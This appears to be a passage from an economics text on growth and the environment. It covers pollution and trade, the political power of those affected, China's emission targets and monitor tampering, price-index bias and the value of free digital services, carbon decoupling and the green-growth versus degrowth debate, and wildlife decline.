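Moving production abroad explains little of the fall in pollution from American manufacturing as a whole. If factories had moved mainly to escape environmental rules, the mix of products still made in the United States would have become much cleaner, and it did not. In the model, foreign competition alone would have left nitrogen oxide emissions in 2008 only about 5 percent below their 1990 level. Competition from Chinese exports eliminated many American jobs, but those exports were not especially concentrated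 in dirty industries. Arik Levinson examined a longer period and also concluded that moving production overseas played at most a minor role.

Averages can hide places where pollution got worse, though. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, and most of the affected plants recycled car batteries. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that lead levels dropped sharply around those plants, while exports of used batteries to Mexico rose and Mexican recyclers increased production. Families living near the Mexican recyclers had no vote on the American rule or, in practice, on where the batteries went. Babies born within two miles of the recyclers became less healthy compared with babies born slightly farther away.

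### Whose complaints count

If regulation did most of the work, income may matter mainly because richer people ask for more regulation. James Boyce had proposed another possibility, that people in richer countries usually have more power to get what they ask for. In his model, a government does not weigh everyone's gains and losses equally. It chooses the amount of pollution that makes this sum as large as possible:

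p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + p₃b₃ + …

Here b is what each person gains or loses from the polluting activity and p is that person's power. Suppose a tannery earns its owner $60 a day and does $10 of harm to each of ten neighbours. If everyone's power is 1, the sum of p × b is 60 − 100 = −40, and the government restrains the tannery. If the owner's power is 3 instead, the sum is 180 − 100 = 80, and the tannery carries on.

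Torras and Boyce used income inequality, literacy, and political rights and civil liberties as proxies for power, which cannot be measured directly. They compared countries on seven indicators, including sulphur dioxide, smoke, sewage bacteria in rivers and access to safe water, while allowing for income. Literacy and rights had particularly strong effects in low-income countries. The study had only one value of each power measure per country, so it could not track changes in power within a country. Countries with high literacy may also be well governed in other ways, which could explain the effect attributed to literacy.

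Harbaugh and colleagues did follow places over time, and their results for democracy were steadier than their results for income. At the same monitor, each extra point on a democracy index running from 0 to 10 went with about 3 micrograms less sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of air, against an average of 49. Other things often change when a country becomes democratic, as they did in Czechoslovakia after 1989, and the comparison accounts well only for income. Still, the link deserves some weight, because it held up in the same data in which the curve did not. Carson (2010) reached a similar view in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve*, a review of the field. He thought that good government, effective regulation and the spread of technology explained the data better than income did, and that they tend to come with higher income but are not guaranteed by it.

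### China's targets and monitors

Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, and for decades after 1978 the Communist Party judged local officials largely by economic growth. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that between 1979 and 1995, provincial leaders with faster-growing economies were more likely to be promoted. Victor Shih and colleagues later disputed this, finding that personal connections, not growth, decided who rose in the party. Under either account, an official had little to gain by closing a dirty factory.

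China's five-year plan for 2001 to 2005 called for a 10 percent cut in sulphur dioxide emissions, but they rose by more than a quarter. The next plan set the same 10 percent goal but made it binding, gave each province a share of the cut and counted the results in officials' evaluations. By 2010 emissions had fallen by 14 percent according to official figures, and satellites also detected a decline.

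Officials mainly reduced the pollution for which they had targets. The same plan set a target for one broad measure of water pollution, the amount of oxygen used up by waste in the water. Matthew Kahn, Pei Li and Daxuan Zhao studied rivers at provincial borders, where a province's pollution can harm its downstream neighbour instead. They found that this measure improved after the plan took effect, but that pollution from heavy metals, which are more poisonous and had no target, did not.

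Some Chinese cities reported less pollution than they had. From the early 2000s the central government rewarded cities for "blue sky" days, those with a score of 100 or below on a pollution index. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang found that about half the cities they examined reported suspiciously many days just under the cutoff. From 2013 the government installed monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing. Greenstone and three colleagues compared each city's reports just before and just after the switch, and found that reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. Poorer cities had underreported more. Some tampering continued under the new system. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the air intakes of monitoring stations, and were later convicted.

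By then the government had begun to cut the pollution itself. Thick smog covered Beijing in January 2013, and residents could compare the official reports with hourly readings that the US embassy took on its roof and published. In September the government ordered the region around Beijing to cut fine particles by 25 percent in four years. Qiang Zhang and colleagues estimate that the average Chinese person's exposure to fine particles fell from 62 to 42 micrograms per cubic metre between 2013 and 2017, while the economy grew by about 30 percent. They attribute most of the fall to stricter standards for power stations and factories, better boilers and cleaner household fuel, and little of it to the weather.

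Beijing's average concentration of fine particles fell from 89.5 micrograms per cubic meter in 2013 to 30.5 in 2024. The official average for China's cities in 2024 was 29.3, still almost six times the World Health Organization's guideline of 5. The University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, which relies on satellites rather than ground monitors, also puts China's fine particle pollution about 40 percent lower in 2023 than in 2014.

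China's air improved abruptly once officials' careers depended on it, whereas income had been rising smoothly for decades. This timing counts against the explanation that China had simply reached the curve's turning point. The fall in pollution also goes against Stern's expectation that growth would outweigh cleaner technology in fast-growing middle-income countries. It seems that technology can outweigh growth even there if a government pushes hard enough.

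China reduced its air pollution without competitive elections, and India's experience suggests that having them is not enough. The air-quality company IQAir put Indians' average exposure to fine particles in 2024 at 51 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with 31 in China. The comparison is unfair to Indian voters because India is much poorer, and smoke from burning crops also crosses state borders. China's leaders responded to public anger about pollution, but they also limited how much of it people could express. In 2015 the journalist Chai Jing released a documentary about smog that drew well over 100 million views online, and censors removed it within about a week.

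Ground-level ozone, which the 2013 plan did not target, rose in many Chinese cities as particle pollution fell, partly because the particles had been absorbing some of the chemicals that form ozone. The cleanup also harmed some of the people with the least say in it. In the winter of 2017, officials in Hebei province, hurrying to meet the deadline, banned coal stoves in some villages before the gas supply was ready. At one unheated school, pupils had lessons in the playground because it was warmer in the sun.

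## New products, better quality and free services that GDP records too low

GDP includes light bulbs, cars and phones but not clean air. Even so, the official figures may greatly understate how much these products have improved. If so, output has grown faster than measured, and growth has done people more good than the figures show.

### How a price index turns spending into output

Statisticians cannot add haircuts to refrigerators, so they add up the money people spend on each and remove inflation. If spending grows by 5 percent in a year and prices by 3 percent, output has grown by about 2 percent. Overstating inflation by one percentage point therefore understates growth by one percentage point, as Klenow and Li (2017) explain in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*.

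Inflation is easy to measure when an identical car costs 3 percent more than it did last year. If this year's car also burns less fuel, part of the 3 percent pays for a better car. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which calculates American inflation, has to estimate that part, and if its estimate is too low, it overstates inflation.

New products cause a different error because they often get much cheaper before the BLS adds them to the fixed basket of goods whose cost the Consumer Price Index (CPI) tracks. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) gives the example of room air conditioners, which Americans were buying widely in 1951 but the BLS added only in 1964. Video recorders cost $1,000 in the late 1970s and $200 by the mid-1980s, but the BLS did not add them until 1987, so the CPI missed that fall in price. When it added them, the BLS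 also did not compare the cost of watching a film at home with the price of a cinema ticket.

### The price of light

In the 1990s William Nordhaus, who had built the Measure of Economic Welfare with James Tobin, studied light, a good whose quality he could measure. He used a light meter to record the glow from 9 kilograms of burning wood and from a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. He combined readings like these with historical wages and prices to work out how much light people's labour could buy.

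The table shows how long a 60-hour week of work would keep the equivalent of one modern bulb lit. The figures are from the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*.

| Source of light | Light from a week's work |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Tallow candles, 18th century | about 10 hours |
| Carbon filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten bulb, 1920 | over 5 months |
| Ordinary bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
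| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

Almost all of the improvement came after 1800. In a radio report by Kestenbaum and Goldstein, Nordhaus describes the gains over the previous 4,000 years as very modest.

A conventional price index tracks the prices of what people buy for light, which was first candles, then kerosene, then electricity. It compares this year's candles with last year's, but never candles with bulbs, and it can also miss improvements in the bulbs. According to HumanProgress' *lighting costs near nothing now*, an electric bulb gave 2.6 lumens (a unit of visible light) per watt in 1883, and a compact fluorescent bulb gave 68 in 1992. If the price of electricity had doubled in between, an index of electricity prices would show the cost of lighting doubling, even though the electricity for a given amount of light would cost about one-thirteenth as much.

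Nordhaus estimated that conventional indices overstated the change in the price of light by about 3.6 percent a year between 1800 and 1992, which compounds to a factor of about 900. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* shows that British lighting became about 1,000 times as efficient between 1700 and 2000, so the size of the technical change is not in much doubt.

Light is an extreme case, however, because bread and haircuts have changed far less. The fall in its price also exaggerates how much people gained. The first few hours of good light changed the evenings of a family that had sat in the dark, but few households would notice if a week's work bought 104 years of light instead of 52.

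### The Boskin Commission

In 1996 a panel of five economists under Michael Boskin reported to the US Senate Finance Committee on the CPI as a whole. The government raised pensions each year in line with the index, so an overstatement cost it a good deal of money. The panel estimated that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

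Quality and new products accounted for 0.6 points of the error. Another 0.4 came from ignoring that shoppers switch to whatever has become relatively cheap, and 0.1 from ignoring their move to discount stores. Only part of the error affected GDP, because the national accounts already used a formula that allows for some of the switching.

Some of the 0.6 rests on careful research. One study of heart attacks found that between 1983 and 1994 the price of treatment rose by 3.3 percent a year, but the price of the extra life it bought fell by 1.1 percent a year because treatment had become much more effective. Other parts are closer to guesses. The panel assumed that shoppers would pay 20 percent extra for the wider choice of fresh fruit and vegetables that had become available over 30 years, and converted this into a bias of 0.6 percent a year for those foods.

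The panel estimated that the CPI had also erred in the other direction, understating the rise in clothing prices by almost 1 percent a year between 1965 and 1985. The New York Review of Books reported that the BLS already made large allowances for quality, and that some economists thought these might be too large by as much as the panel thought they were too small.

The bias is also unlikely to have always been this large. If inflation had been overstated by 1.1 points a year for a century, living standards at the start would have been only about a third of what the official figures imply. The Boskin Commission recognised that such calculations imply implausible poverty in the nineteenth century, and suggested that the CPI may have understated the rise in rents before 1973. The 1.1-point estimate does not apply to the present index either. The BLS had made seven changes to its methods by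 June 1999, according to GAO's *Consumer Price Index*, a report by the congressional audit office.

### When a better restaurant replaces a worse one

Klenow and Li's article draws on a research paper by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018), who studied an error that the panel had not considered. When a product disappears and its maker does not replace it, the BLS usually assumes that its price would have risen as much as the prices of similar products still on sale. But products often disappear because a competitor has brought out something better or cheaper.

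Suppose that 80 percent of products do not change and their prices rise by 4 percent. The makers of another 10 percent improve them, so their prices fall by 6 percent after adjusting for quality. Rivals replace the last 10 percent with better products, and quality-adjusted prices again fall by 6 percent. True inflation is 2 percent. Statisticians leave out the last group and average the other two, which gives 2.9 percent, so they understate growth by 0.9 percentage points.

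To estimate the error in real data, Aghion and colleagues used the fact that customers leave old producers for better new ones. Their formula is

missing growth = ln(old share of survivors / new share of survivors) / (σ − 1)

Survivors are workplaces that operate in both years. Their share is measured by employment because sales figures were not available for most of the economy. The number σ measures how readily customers switch between sellers. If survivors' share falls from 98 to 97 percent in a year and σ is 3, missing growth is about half a percentage point. A higher σ makes missing growth smaller, because a slight advantage then draws away many customers.

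"Missing Growth from Creative Destruction" estimates that official statistics missed 0.54 percentage points of growth a year in American businesses outside farming between 1983 and 2013, on top of measured productivity growth of 1.87 percent a year. Using an earlier estimate of 0.6 points, Klenow and Li calculate that the correction would raise the incomes of Americans born in 1984 by about 17 percent relative to their parents' incomes.

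Over 60 percent of the missing growth came from restaurants, hotels and shops, and only about 2 percent from manufacturing. A chain's new branch counts as a better product if it takes business from older places. That is often reasonable, but some new branches may win customers only because people have moved to a new suburb. The estimate also drops to 0.23 points if new workplaces count from their first year instead of after five years. Some growth has probably gone unrecorded, though half a point a year is far from certain.

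### What people ask for giving up search

Even a perfect price index weights each good by its share of spending, so a free web search has no weight. GDP includes the advertising that pays for the search, but the value to users may be much larger. Economists call this value consumer surplus, which is the most a person would pay for something minus what she does pay.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure the value of free online services in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*. They asked Facebook users to choose between keeping the service and giving it up for a month in return for a sum of money. The sum varied from user to user, and the median value is the sum at which half of them accept. To encourage honest answers, the researchers carried out the choice of one in every 200 participants. The median was about $48 a month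 in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

The researchers also asked about whole categories of service. These questions were hypothetical because nobody could stop thousands of people from searching the web for a year. According to MIT Sloan, the median user would want $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps.

With the economists Erwin Diewert and Kevin Fox, they then proposed GDP-B (B for benefits), which adds the surplus from new and free goods to ordinary GDP. For example, a country of a million people might have an output of $50 billion a year. If a free service appears and ten years later each person would want $500 a year to give it up, the service adds $500 million, or 1 percent of output. This raises growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year over the decade. Their estimate for Facebook in the United States was similar, at 0.05 to 0.11 points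 a year. Unlike most welfare totals that economists have built since 1972, GDP-B doesn't subtract pollution or other harm.

People cannot spend these sums, and their incomes do not limit how much they ask for. The sums for search, email and maps add up to $29,592, close to the median American adult's whole income at the time. People would pay much less to keep these services. In a national survey, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that Americans would demand far more to stop using social media than they would pay to use it. He suggested that some platforms may be "wasting time goods", which people use a lot but do not value much on reflection.

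Older goods also provided a surplus that GDP never recorded. People in 1950 might have asked for a fortune to give up tap water, penicillin or the radio. Counting the surplus from the internet but not from these older goods would make recent growth look better than earlier growth merely because we left out the earlier surplus.

### Can free services explain the productivity slowdown?

American productivity growth fell sharply after about 2004, as smartphones and social media were spreading, so some economists suspected that growth had continued in forms that GDP could not record. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that without the slowdown, American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher. The largest estimate he found of the internet's value was less than a third of that. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no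 larger in those that used digital technology heavily.

At the later figure of $17,530 per person, search would be worth $3.5 trillion a year to 200 million Americans. That total does not show that unrecorded value explains the slowdown, because Google was already popular in 2004. Unrecorded value could explain the slowdown only if it grew faster after that date than before it.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the growth statistics miss when new products replace old ones was 0.17 percentage points a year higher in 2006–13 than in 1996–2005, while measured growth was 1.7 points lower. Counting this missed growth would raise estimated growth in both periods, but it too would leave most of the slowdown in place.

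### Users who would pay for a platform to disappear

Asking people how much they would want to be paid to give something up can also overstate its value. Before the American elections of November 2018, Hunt Allcott and three colleagues asked over 2,700 Facebook users how much they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a random group of those willing to do it for $102 to deactivate, and compared them with the others who were willing.

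People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news but held less polarised political views, and they reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. Afterwards they asked for up to 14 percent less money to stay away for another four weeks. Weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group.

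This suggests that habit had inflated the first valuations, but not that Facebook was worthless. The gain in well-being from staying off it was small, and people still wanted most of the original sum to do so again. They may reasonably value news and contact with friends even if neither makes them happier.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a more serious problem, which is that people who would need to be paid to give up a free service by themselves may still prefer that they and their peers all give it up. They asked over 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to stop using TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it. The average was $59. When asked about a case in which the other participating students at their university left too, TikTok users would pay an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, off the platform. For Instagram,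 the students wanted $47 to leave by themselves and would pay $10 for everyone to leave.

A student who quits TikTok on her own misses what her friends are talking about, so much of her $59 compensates her for being left out, which happens only because the others are still on it. GDP-B would add the $59 as a benefit, even though the students' other answer implies a loss of $28. Students on a campus are an unusual group, and someone who uses Facebook to keep up with distant relatives might answer differently. The problem should be much smaller for search, because other people's searches don't exclude a person who gives it up.

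Users' dependence on each other also helps a platform make money. Boing Boing's *Facebook is worth much less to its users than search and email* (2018) argues that Facebook turns more of its value to users into profit than search or email companies do. Facebook users can't switch to another service as easily as email users can, because their friends are all on Facebook.

### Chatbots, and who profits from better goods

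Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the same method to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. In 2025 they reported that American users wanted an average of $98 to give it up for a month. Multiplying that by 82 million users and twelve months gives a value of about $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in revenue for the main companies providing the technology. Stanford University's AI Index put the value to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

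These estimates have the same weaknesses as those for social media. A job applicant may want a lot of money to give up a chatbot while her rivals use one to write their applications, yet prefer that nobody had one. The surveys cannot detect this because they measure only how much money each person would want to give up the tools while everyone else keeps them. GDP may also already include some of the value when people use the tools to produce more at work.

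Nearly all the goods in this group come from firms that profit by improving them. Bulb makers sold more bulbs by making them brighter, better restaurants take customers from worse ones, and search companies need users to sell advertising. These firms had a reason to improve their products even though statisticians recorded too little of the improvement. Profit is less closely tied to benefit for a platform like TikTok, which earns money from the time people spend on it whether or not they are glad they spent it.

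The worry about incomplete measures mainly concerns goods that nobody earns money by providing, such as clean air. Measuring the price of light perfectly since 1800 would have raised the growth figures for Victorian Britain without making the air in Manchester any cleaner.

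## Carbon and materials: how far output has decoupled

A stable climate is another good that nobody earns money by providing. In the early studies, carbon dioxide emissions, unlike smoke, showed no sign of falling as incomes rose. Some rich countries have since cut their emissions for years while their economies grew. Economists call this decoupling, and now mainly debate whether it is fast enough.

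### Relative and absolute decoupling

Decoupling is relative if an environmental pressure grows more slowly than output, and absolute if it falls while output grows. Suppose a country's output grows by 3 percent a year for ten years, a total of 34 percent. If carbon dioxide per unit of output falls by 2 percent a year, emissions end up 10 percent higher, so the decoupling is only relative. If carbon dioxide per unit of output falls by 5 percent a year, emissions end up 20 percent lower, and the decoupling is absolute.

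The result also depends on how we assign emissions to countries. Territorial accounts cover emissions within a country's borders, and governments report these figures under the UN climate treaty. Consumption-based accounts assign emissions to the country that buys the final product. If Britain closes a steelworks and imports the same steel from China, its territorial emissions fall, but its consumption-based emissions stay the same, or rise if the Chinese furnace is dirtier.

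*A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) covers 835 studies selected from more than 11,000 references. It found that relative decoupling was common and lasting absolute decoupling was rare, although some industrialised countries had recently achieved absolute decoupling for carbon dioxide. The reductions were weaker in consumption-based accounts than in territorial ones. One of the studies found that Britain's cuts in domestic emissions between 1992 and 2004 were outweighed by emissions from making its imports.

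### How fast carbon per unit of output has to fall

We can write emissions from energy as the product of four factors:

emissions = population × (output / population) × (energy / output) × (carbon dioxide / energy)

The first two factors multiply to total output. If output grows by 3 percent a year, the product of the last two must fall by 2.9 percent a year just to keep emissions level, because 1/1.03 is about 0.971. More generally,

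1 − m = (1 + g)(1 − d)

where g is the growth rate of output, d is the yearly fall in carbon dioxide per unit of output, and m is the yearly fall in emissions.

According to the UN's latest Emissions Gap Report, as summarised in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), greenhouse gas emissions must be 45 percent below their 2025 level by 2035 to return warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Governments' current plans would cut them by at most 15 percent. The table shows what each path requires if output grows by 3 percent a year and carbon dioxide emissions fall at the same rate as those of the other gases. The last column assumes that energy per unit of output falls by 2 percent a year.

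| Emissions in 2035 compared with 2025 | Yearly fall in emissions | Yearly fall needed in carbon per unit of output | Yearly fall needed in carbon per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 15 percent lower (current plans) | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 45 percent lower (1.5°C) | 5.8% | 8.5% | 6.7% |

The world has never come close to cutting carbon per unit of output by 8.5 percent a year. Between 1960 and 2014, output grew by 3.5 percent a year and carbon dioxide emissions by 2.5 percent, so carbon per unit of output fell by about 1 percent a year. Between 2000 and 2014, both grew by 2.8 percent a year, so carbon per unit of output did not fall. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that fossil emissions grew by 0.9 percent a year over the past decade. If output grew by about 3 percent a year over that decade, carbon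 per unit of output fell by about 2 percent a year, faster than before but too slowly to stop emissions rising.

Without economic growth, the required fall would be 5.8 percent a year instead of 8.5, so growth accounts for about a third of it.

Most of the improvement probably has to come from using cleaner energy rather than less energy. Haberl and Wiedenhofer's review found that output has not decoupled from useful energy, the heat and motion that machines deliver. Countries have saved energy mostly by wasting less of it before it becomes useful, as when an electric motor replaces a petrol engine that loses most of its fuel's energy as heat. Such savings run out once little is wasted, but carbon per unit of energy can in principle fall to zero.

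### Counting the countries that have done it

The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a British think tank, compared output with consumption-based emissions in 113 countries. Human Progress' *global economy is decoupling emissions from growth* quotes its results. Between 2015 and 2023, 43 countries achieved absolute decoupling, meaning that their emissions fell while output grew, compared with 32 between 2006 and 2015. Those 43 countries produce about 46 percent of world output. ECIU's headline figure of 92 percent also includes countries with relative decoupling, such as China, where emissions rose more slowly than output. John Lang, a co-author of the report, calls decoupling "the norm, not the exception" in Euronews (2025), which is true only if relative decoupling counts.

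The increase looks solid. ECIU's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth* reports that using different start and end years changed the share of world emissions from countries with absolute decoupling by only a few percentage points. The Global Carbon Budget, an annual assessment by more than 140 researchers, found a similar trend using its own criteria. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, reports that 40 economies significantly reduced fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 between 2006 and 2015. Those 40 produce only 26 percent of the world's fossil emissions.

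An earlier study by Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues examined how 18 countries cut both their territorial and consumption-based emissions between 2005 and 2015, by a median of 2.4 percent a year. According to Haberl and his co-authors, a smaller share of fossil fuels in the energy supply explained almost half of the reduction, and lower energy use explained a little over a third. Le Quéré's team linked the cuts to policies that promoted renewable energy and efficiency. Slow growth, of only 1 to 2 percent a year in most of these economies, also helped.

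### Were the cuts fast enough for Paris?

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) tested whether countries with absolute decoupling were on course to meet those goals. They counted a country as decoupled if its output rose every year from 2013 to 2019 while its consumption-based emissions trended down. Of the 36 high-income countries they examined, eleven qualified, including Britain, France, Germany and Canada.

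Vogel and Hickel then gave each country a share of the carbon dioxide that the world could still emit with an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The shares were proportional to population and ignored past emissions. To stay within them, the 11 countries would on average have had to cut emissions by 30 percent a year by 2025. They had been cutting them by 1.6 percent a year. At that pace, they would take more than 220 years to reduce emissions by 95 percent and would emit 27 times their share. Vogel and Hickel concluded that the countries' record did not deserve to be called green growth.

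This result depends heavily on the choice of target. If a person's emissions start at E tonnes a year and fall by a fraction m each year, they add up to E/m tonnes, so the required m is E divided by that person's share of the remaining budget. Vogel and Hickel put British emissions at 6.9 tonnes per person in 2022. The next table divides the 2026 budgets equally among 8.3 billion people.

| Warming limit (even chance) | World budget from 2026 (billion tonnes) | Share per person (tonnes) | Yearly cut needed from 6.9 tonnes |
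|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 18 | 38% |
| 1.7°C | 510 | 61 | 11% |
| 2°C | 1,035 | 125 | 5.5% |

Britain cut its emissions by 3.1 percent a year in 2013–19, which is far too slow for 1.5°C but more than half the rate needed for 2°C. The rate actually needed is somewhat higher, because the carbon budgets also have to cover deforestation and international flights and shipping, which the British figure omits. Most of the other ten countries are further from the rates they need.

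Ending growth would hardly help meet the 1.5°C target. Vogel and Hickel calculate that by 2025 Britain needed to cut emissions by 16 percent a year, and that with continued growth this meant cutting carbon per unit of output by 17.4 percent a year. Growth adds the other 1.4 points. They also acknowledge that even the published scenarios for sharply reducing energy demand in European countries fall slightly short of their 1.5°C test. Because every available policy fails this test, it is not much help in choosing between them.

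Growth matters more when a target is nearly within reach. Britain was reducing carbon per unit of output by 5.3 percent a year, which would almost meet the 2°C requirement in the table if the economy weren't growing. With growth at its 2013–19 pace, Britain would need to cut it by nearly 8 percent a year. This comparison assumes that technology would improve just as fast without growth, an assumption Vogel and Hickel warn against.

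The data scientist Hannah Ritchie is optimistic about decoupling but treats speed as the real question. According to Parrique, in *A response to Hannah Ritchie*, she accepts that current rates are far too low. ECIU bases its case for green growth on the trend, as more countries cut emissions in each period than in the one before. Mair replies in *Can we really have green growth?* that the early gains may have been the easy ones, such as replacing coal with gas, and that progress could slow when only the harder industries are left.

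### Raw materials

Evidence for decoupling is much weaker for raw materials, which include metals, sand, timber, crops and fossil fuels. World output grew 27-fold between 1900 and 2010 while material extraction grew 11-fold, according to a study in the 835-paper review. This relative decoupling stopped around 2000, when extraction began growing about as fast as output, partly because China was building cities and factories so quickly. In 2024 the UN's International Resource Panel put extraction at over 100 billion tonnes a year, more than three times the 1970 level.

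Much of the apparent decoupling of material use from output in several rich countries came from importing goods whose materials were extracted elsewhere. The usual measure, domestic material consumption, adds what a country extracts and imports and subtracts what it exports. It counts an imported car at its own weight and leaves out the ore, rock and coal that went into making it. Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues calculated a material footprint that includes these, wherever they came from. They found that a country with 10 percent more output had a footprint about 6 percent larger on average, which is still relative decoupling. But in several rich economies whose domestic figures had improved, the footprint had grown roughly in step with output. Haberl and his co-authors report that other footprint studies often find the same. Where material use has actually fallen, the economy has usually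 been in recession or growing very slowly.

These results show that growth still requires extracting a lot of material, but the weight of that material is a poor guide to the harm done. A tonne of gravel counts the same as a tonne of coal or of copper ore from a mine that poisons a river. A country could clean up its mines, or replace coal with wind turbines, and greatly reduce the damage while its material footprint fell by much less.

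Jason Hickel has argued that the world as a whole cannot achieve absolute decoupling from material use, and that growth must therefore slow. The Breakthrough Institute's *Green Growth Is Still Possible* disputes this. Past data cannot show whether absolute decoupling is impossible. Use of steel, copper and cement has levelled off in some rich countries, perhaps because they have built most of the roads and buildings they need. But levelling off is not the same as falling, and most of the world's people live in countries that are still building.

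### Green growth and degrowth

The two camps agree on more than their names suggest:

| | Green growth | Degrowth |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling so far | Real, spreading and able to speed up | Real for carbon in some countries, but far too slow |
| Remedies | Renewable energy, efficiency, carbon prices | Renewable energy and efficiency, plus less flying, meat, fast fashion and other high-carbon consumption |
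| Output in rich countries | Should keep growing | Should not be a goal, and may fall |
| Output in poor countries | Should grow | Should grow enough to give everyone a decent living standard |

Mair argues that growth has offset most of the benefit of cleaner technology. On his growth rates, if carbon per unit of output had fallen as it did after 1990 but output had grown half as fast, emissions by 2023 would have been about 40 percent lower than they were. With no growth, they would have been over 60 percent lower. He doesn't propose that the world should have stopped growing in 1990, and much of the lost output would have been China's and India's. His calculation also assumes that cleaner power stations and factories would have appeared just as quickly with less investment.

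Vogel and Hickel want governments to cut emissions by reducing particular kinds of consumption, not by shrinking GDP, and to protect livelihoods with shorter working hours, guaranteed jobs and public services. In one scenario they cite, energy demand in 30 European countries falls by 55 percent by 2050, with about half of the reduction coming from people using less. That would achieve far more than ending growth of 1 or 2 percent a year, so calculations based on growth rates understate what their programme could do. Voters would also have to accept much more change. Vogel and Hickel note that even a brief fall in GDP now counts as a crisis and can cause hardship.

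Researchers have mostly taken growth for granted. Of 125 studies that Haberl and Wiedenhofer's team sampled, 64 percent took a green-growth approach and 3 percent questioned whether growth should come first. Many recommended more efficiency and better technology even when they had found no absolute decoupling. The dispute continues, and *A response to the World Inequality Lab* (Parrique 2026) applies the degrowth case to a new set of scenarios for global justice.

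Degrowth writers are right that no large economy has yet sustained emissions cuts as fast as the Paris goals require. But in countries growing by 1 or 2 percent a year, emissions depend far more on how quickly they replace fossil fuels than on whether they grow.

### Why carbon is harder to control than smoke

When West German voters demanded that power stations remove sulphur, they breathed cleaner air within a few years. But a country that produces 1 percent of the world's carbon dioxide and halves its emissions pays the whole cost, while the world total falls by only half a percent and people everywhere share the benefit. Most of those who will suffer from its emissions live in other countries or have not been born. A farmer in Bangladesh whose fields flood has no vote in the United States, which produces 13 percent of fossil emissions, or in the European Union, which produces 6 percent.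 China produces 32 percent, and its citizens cannot vote their government out.

Carbon dioxide also accumulates. Smoke clears within days when the fires go out, but much of the carbon dioxide from Manchester's mills is still in the air. The concentration is now 54 percent above its pre-industrial level. Land and oceans absorb only about half of each year's emissions, so a modest cut slows the rise without stopping it, and the planet keeps warming until emissions are close to zero. A government that acts only after its voters feel the damage will therefore be too late to prevent most of it.

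Even so, early subsidies in a few countries helped make solar panels and wind turbines cheap enough for people elsewhere to buy them just to save money. Growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add each year. The 2026 Global Carbon Budget projects a 0.4 percent fall in fossil emissions, the first since the pandemic year of 2020. Part of the fall comes from the war in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and made oil expensive, and Le Quéré expects emissions to rebound when the oil crisis ends. Emissions from land use, including deforestation and peat fires, increased by more than fossil emissions fell, so total carbon dioxide emissions still rose, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

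Governments also protected drivers from the high prices that were reducing oil use. India and Japan fix the price of petrol and diesel, and CSIRO reports that road emissions did not fall in either country in response to the crisis. Some European governments held fuel prices down too. Their voters wanted cheap fuel, and most of the people the extra carbon dioxide will harm had no say in the decision.

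## Wildlife and natural capital: the goods that fell as output grew

Wild animals cannot vote, just as people abroad and people not yet born cannot vote on a country's carbon emissions. Wildlife also has the worst record of the goods that GDP omits. It declined in every region that the OECD's historians examined, while health and schooling mostly improved as countries grew richer.

The broadest review comes from IPBES, a scientific panel on biodiversity with more than 130 member governments. In 2019 it estimated that about a million species of animals and plants face extinction, many within decades. This is an extrapolation, because biologists have assessed only a small share of all species. In the groups they know well, about 25 percent of species are at risk. IPBES assumed 10 percent for insects, which make up about 5.5 million of an estimated 8 million species. Applying 25 percent to the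 other species brings the total to about 1.2 million. Nearly half of that total comes from the insect figure, which is based on limited data.

IPBES named changes in the use of land and sea as the largest cause of wildlife loss, followed by hunting, fishing and logging. Both causes are mostly ways of producing measured output. Climate change, pollution and invasive species came next. Of the 18 kinds of benefit from nature that the panel assessed, 14 had declined since 1970, including pollination and flood protection. Those that increased were mainly things people sell, such as food and timber.

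### What fell by 73 percent

The most widely quoted figure on wildlife comes from the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London (ZSL) produces for the conservation group WWF. The index tracks populations, meaning animals of one species counted in one place. Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026) reports that in the 2026 edition, 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species fell by an average of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022. Daily Sabah's *Global wildlife populations decline 73% over 5 decades* (2026) gives average falls of 85 percent in fresh water, 69 percent on land and 59 percent at sea.

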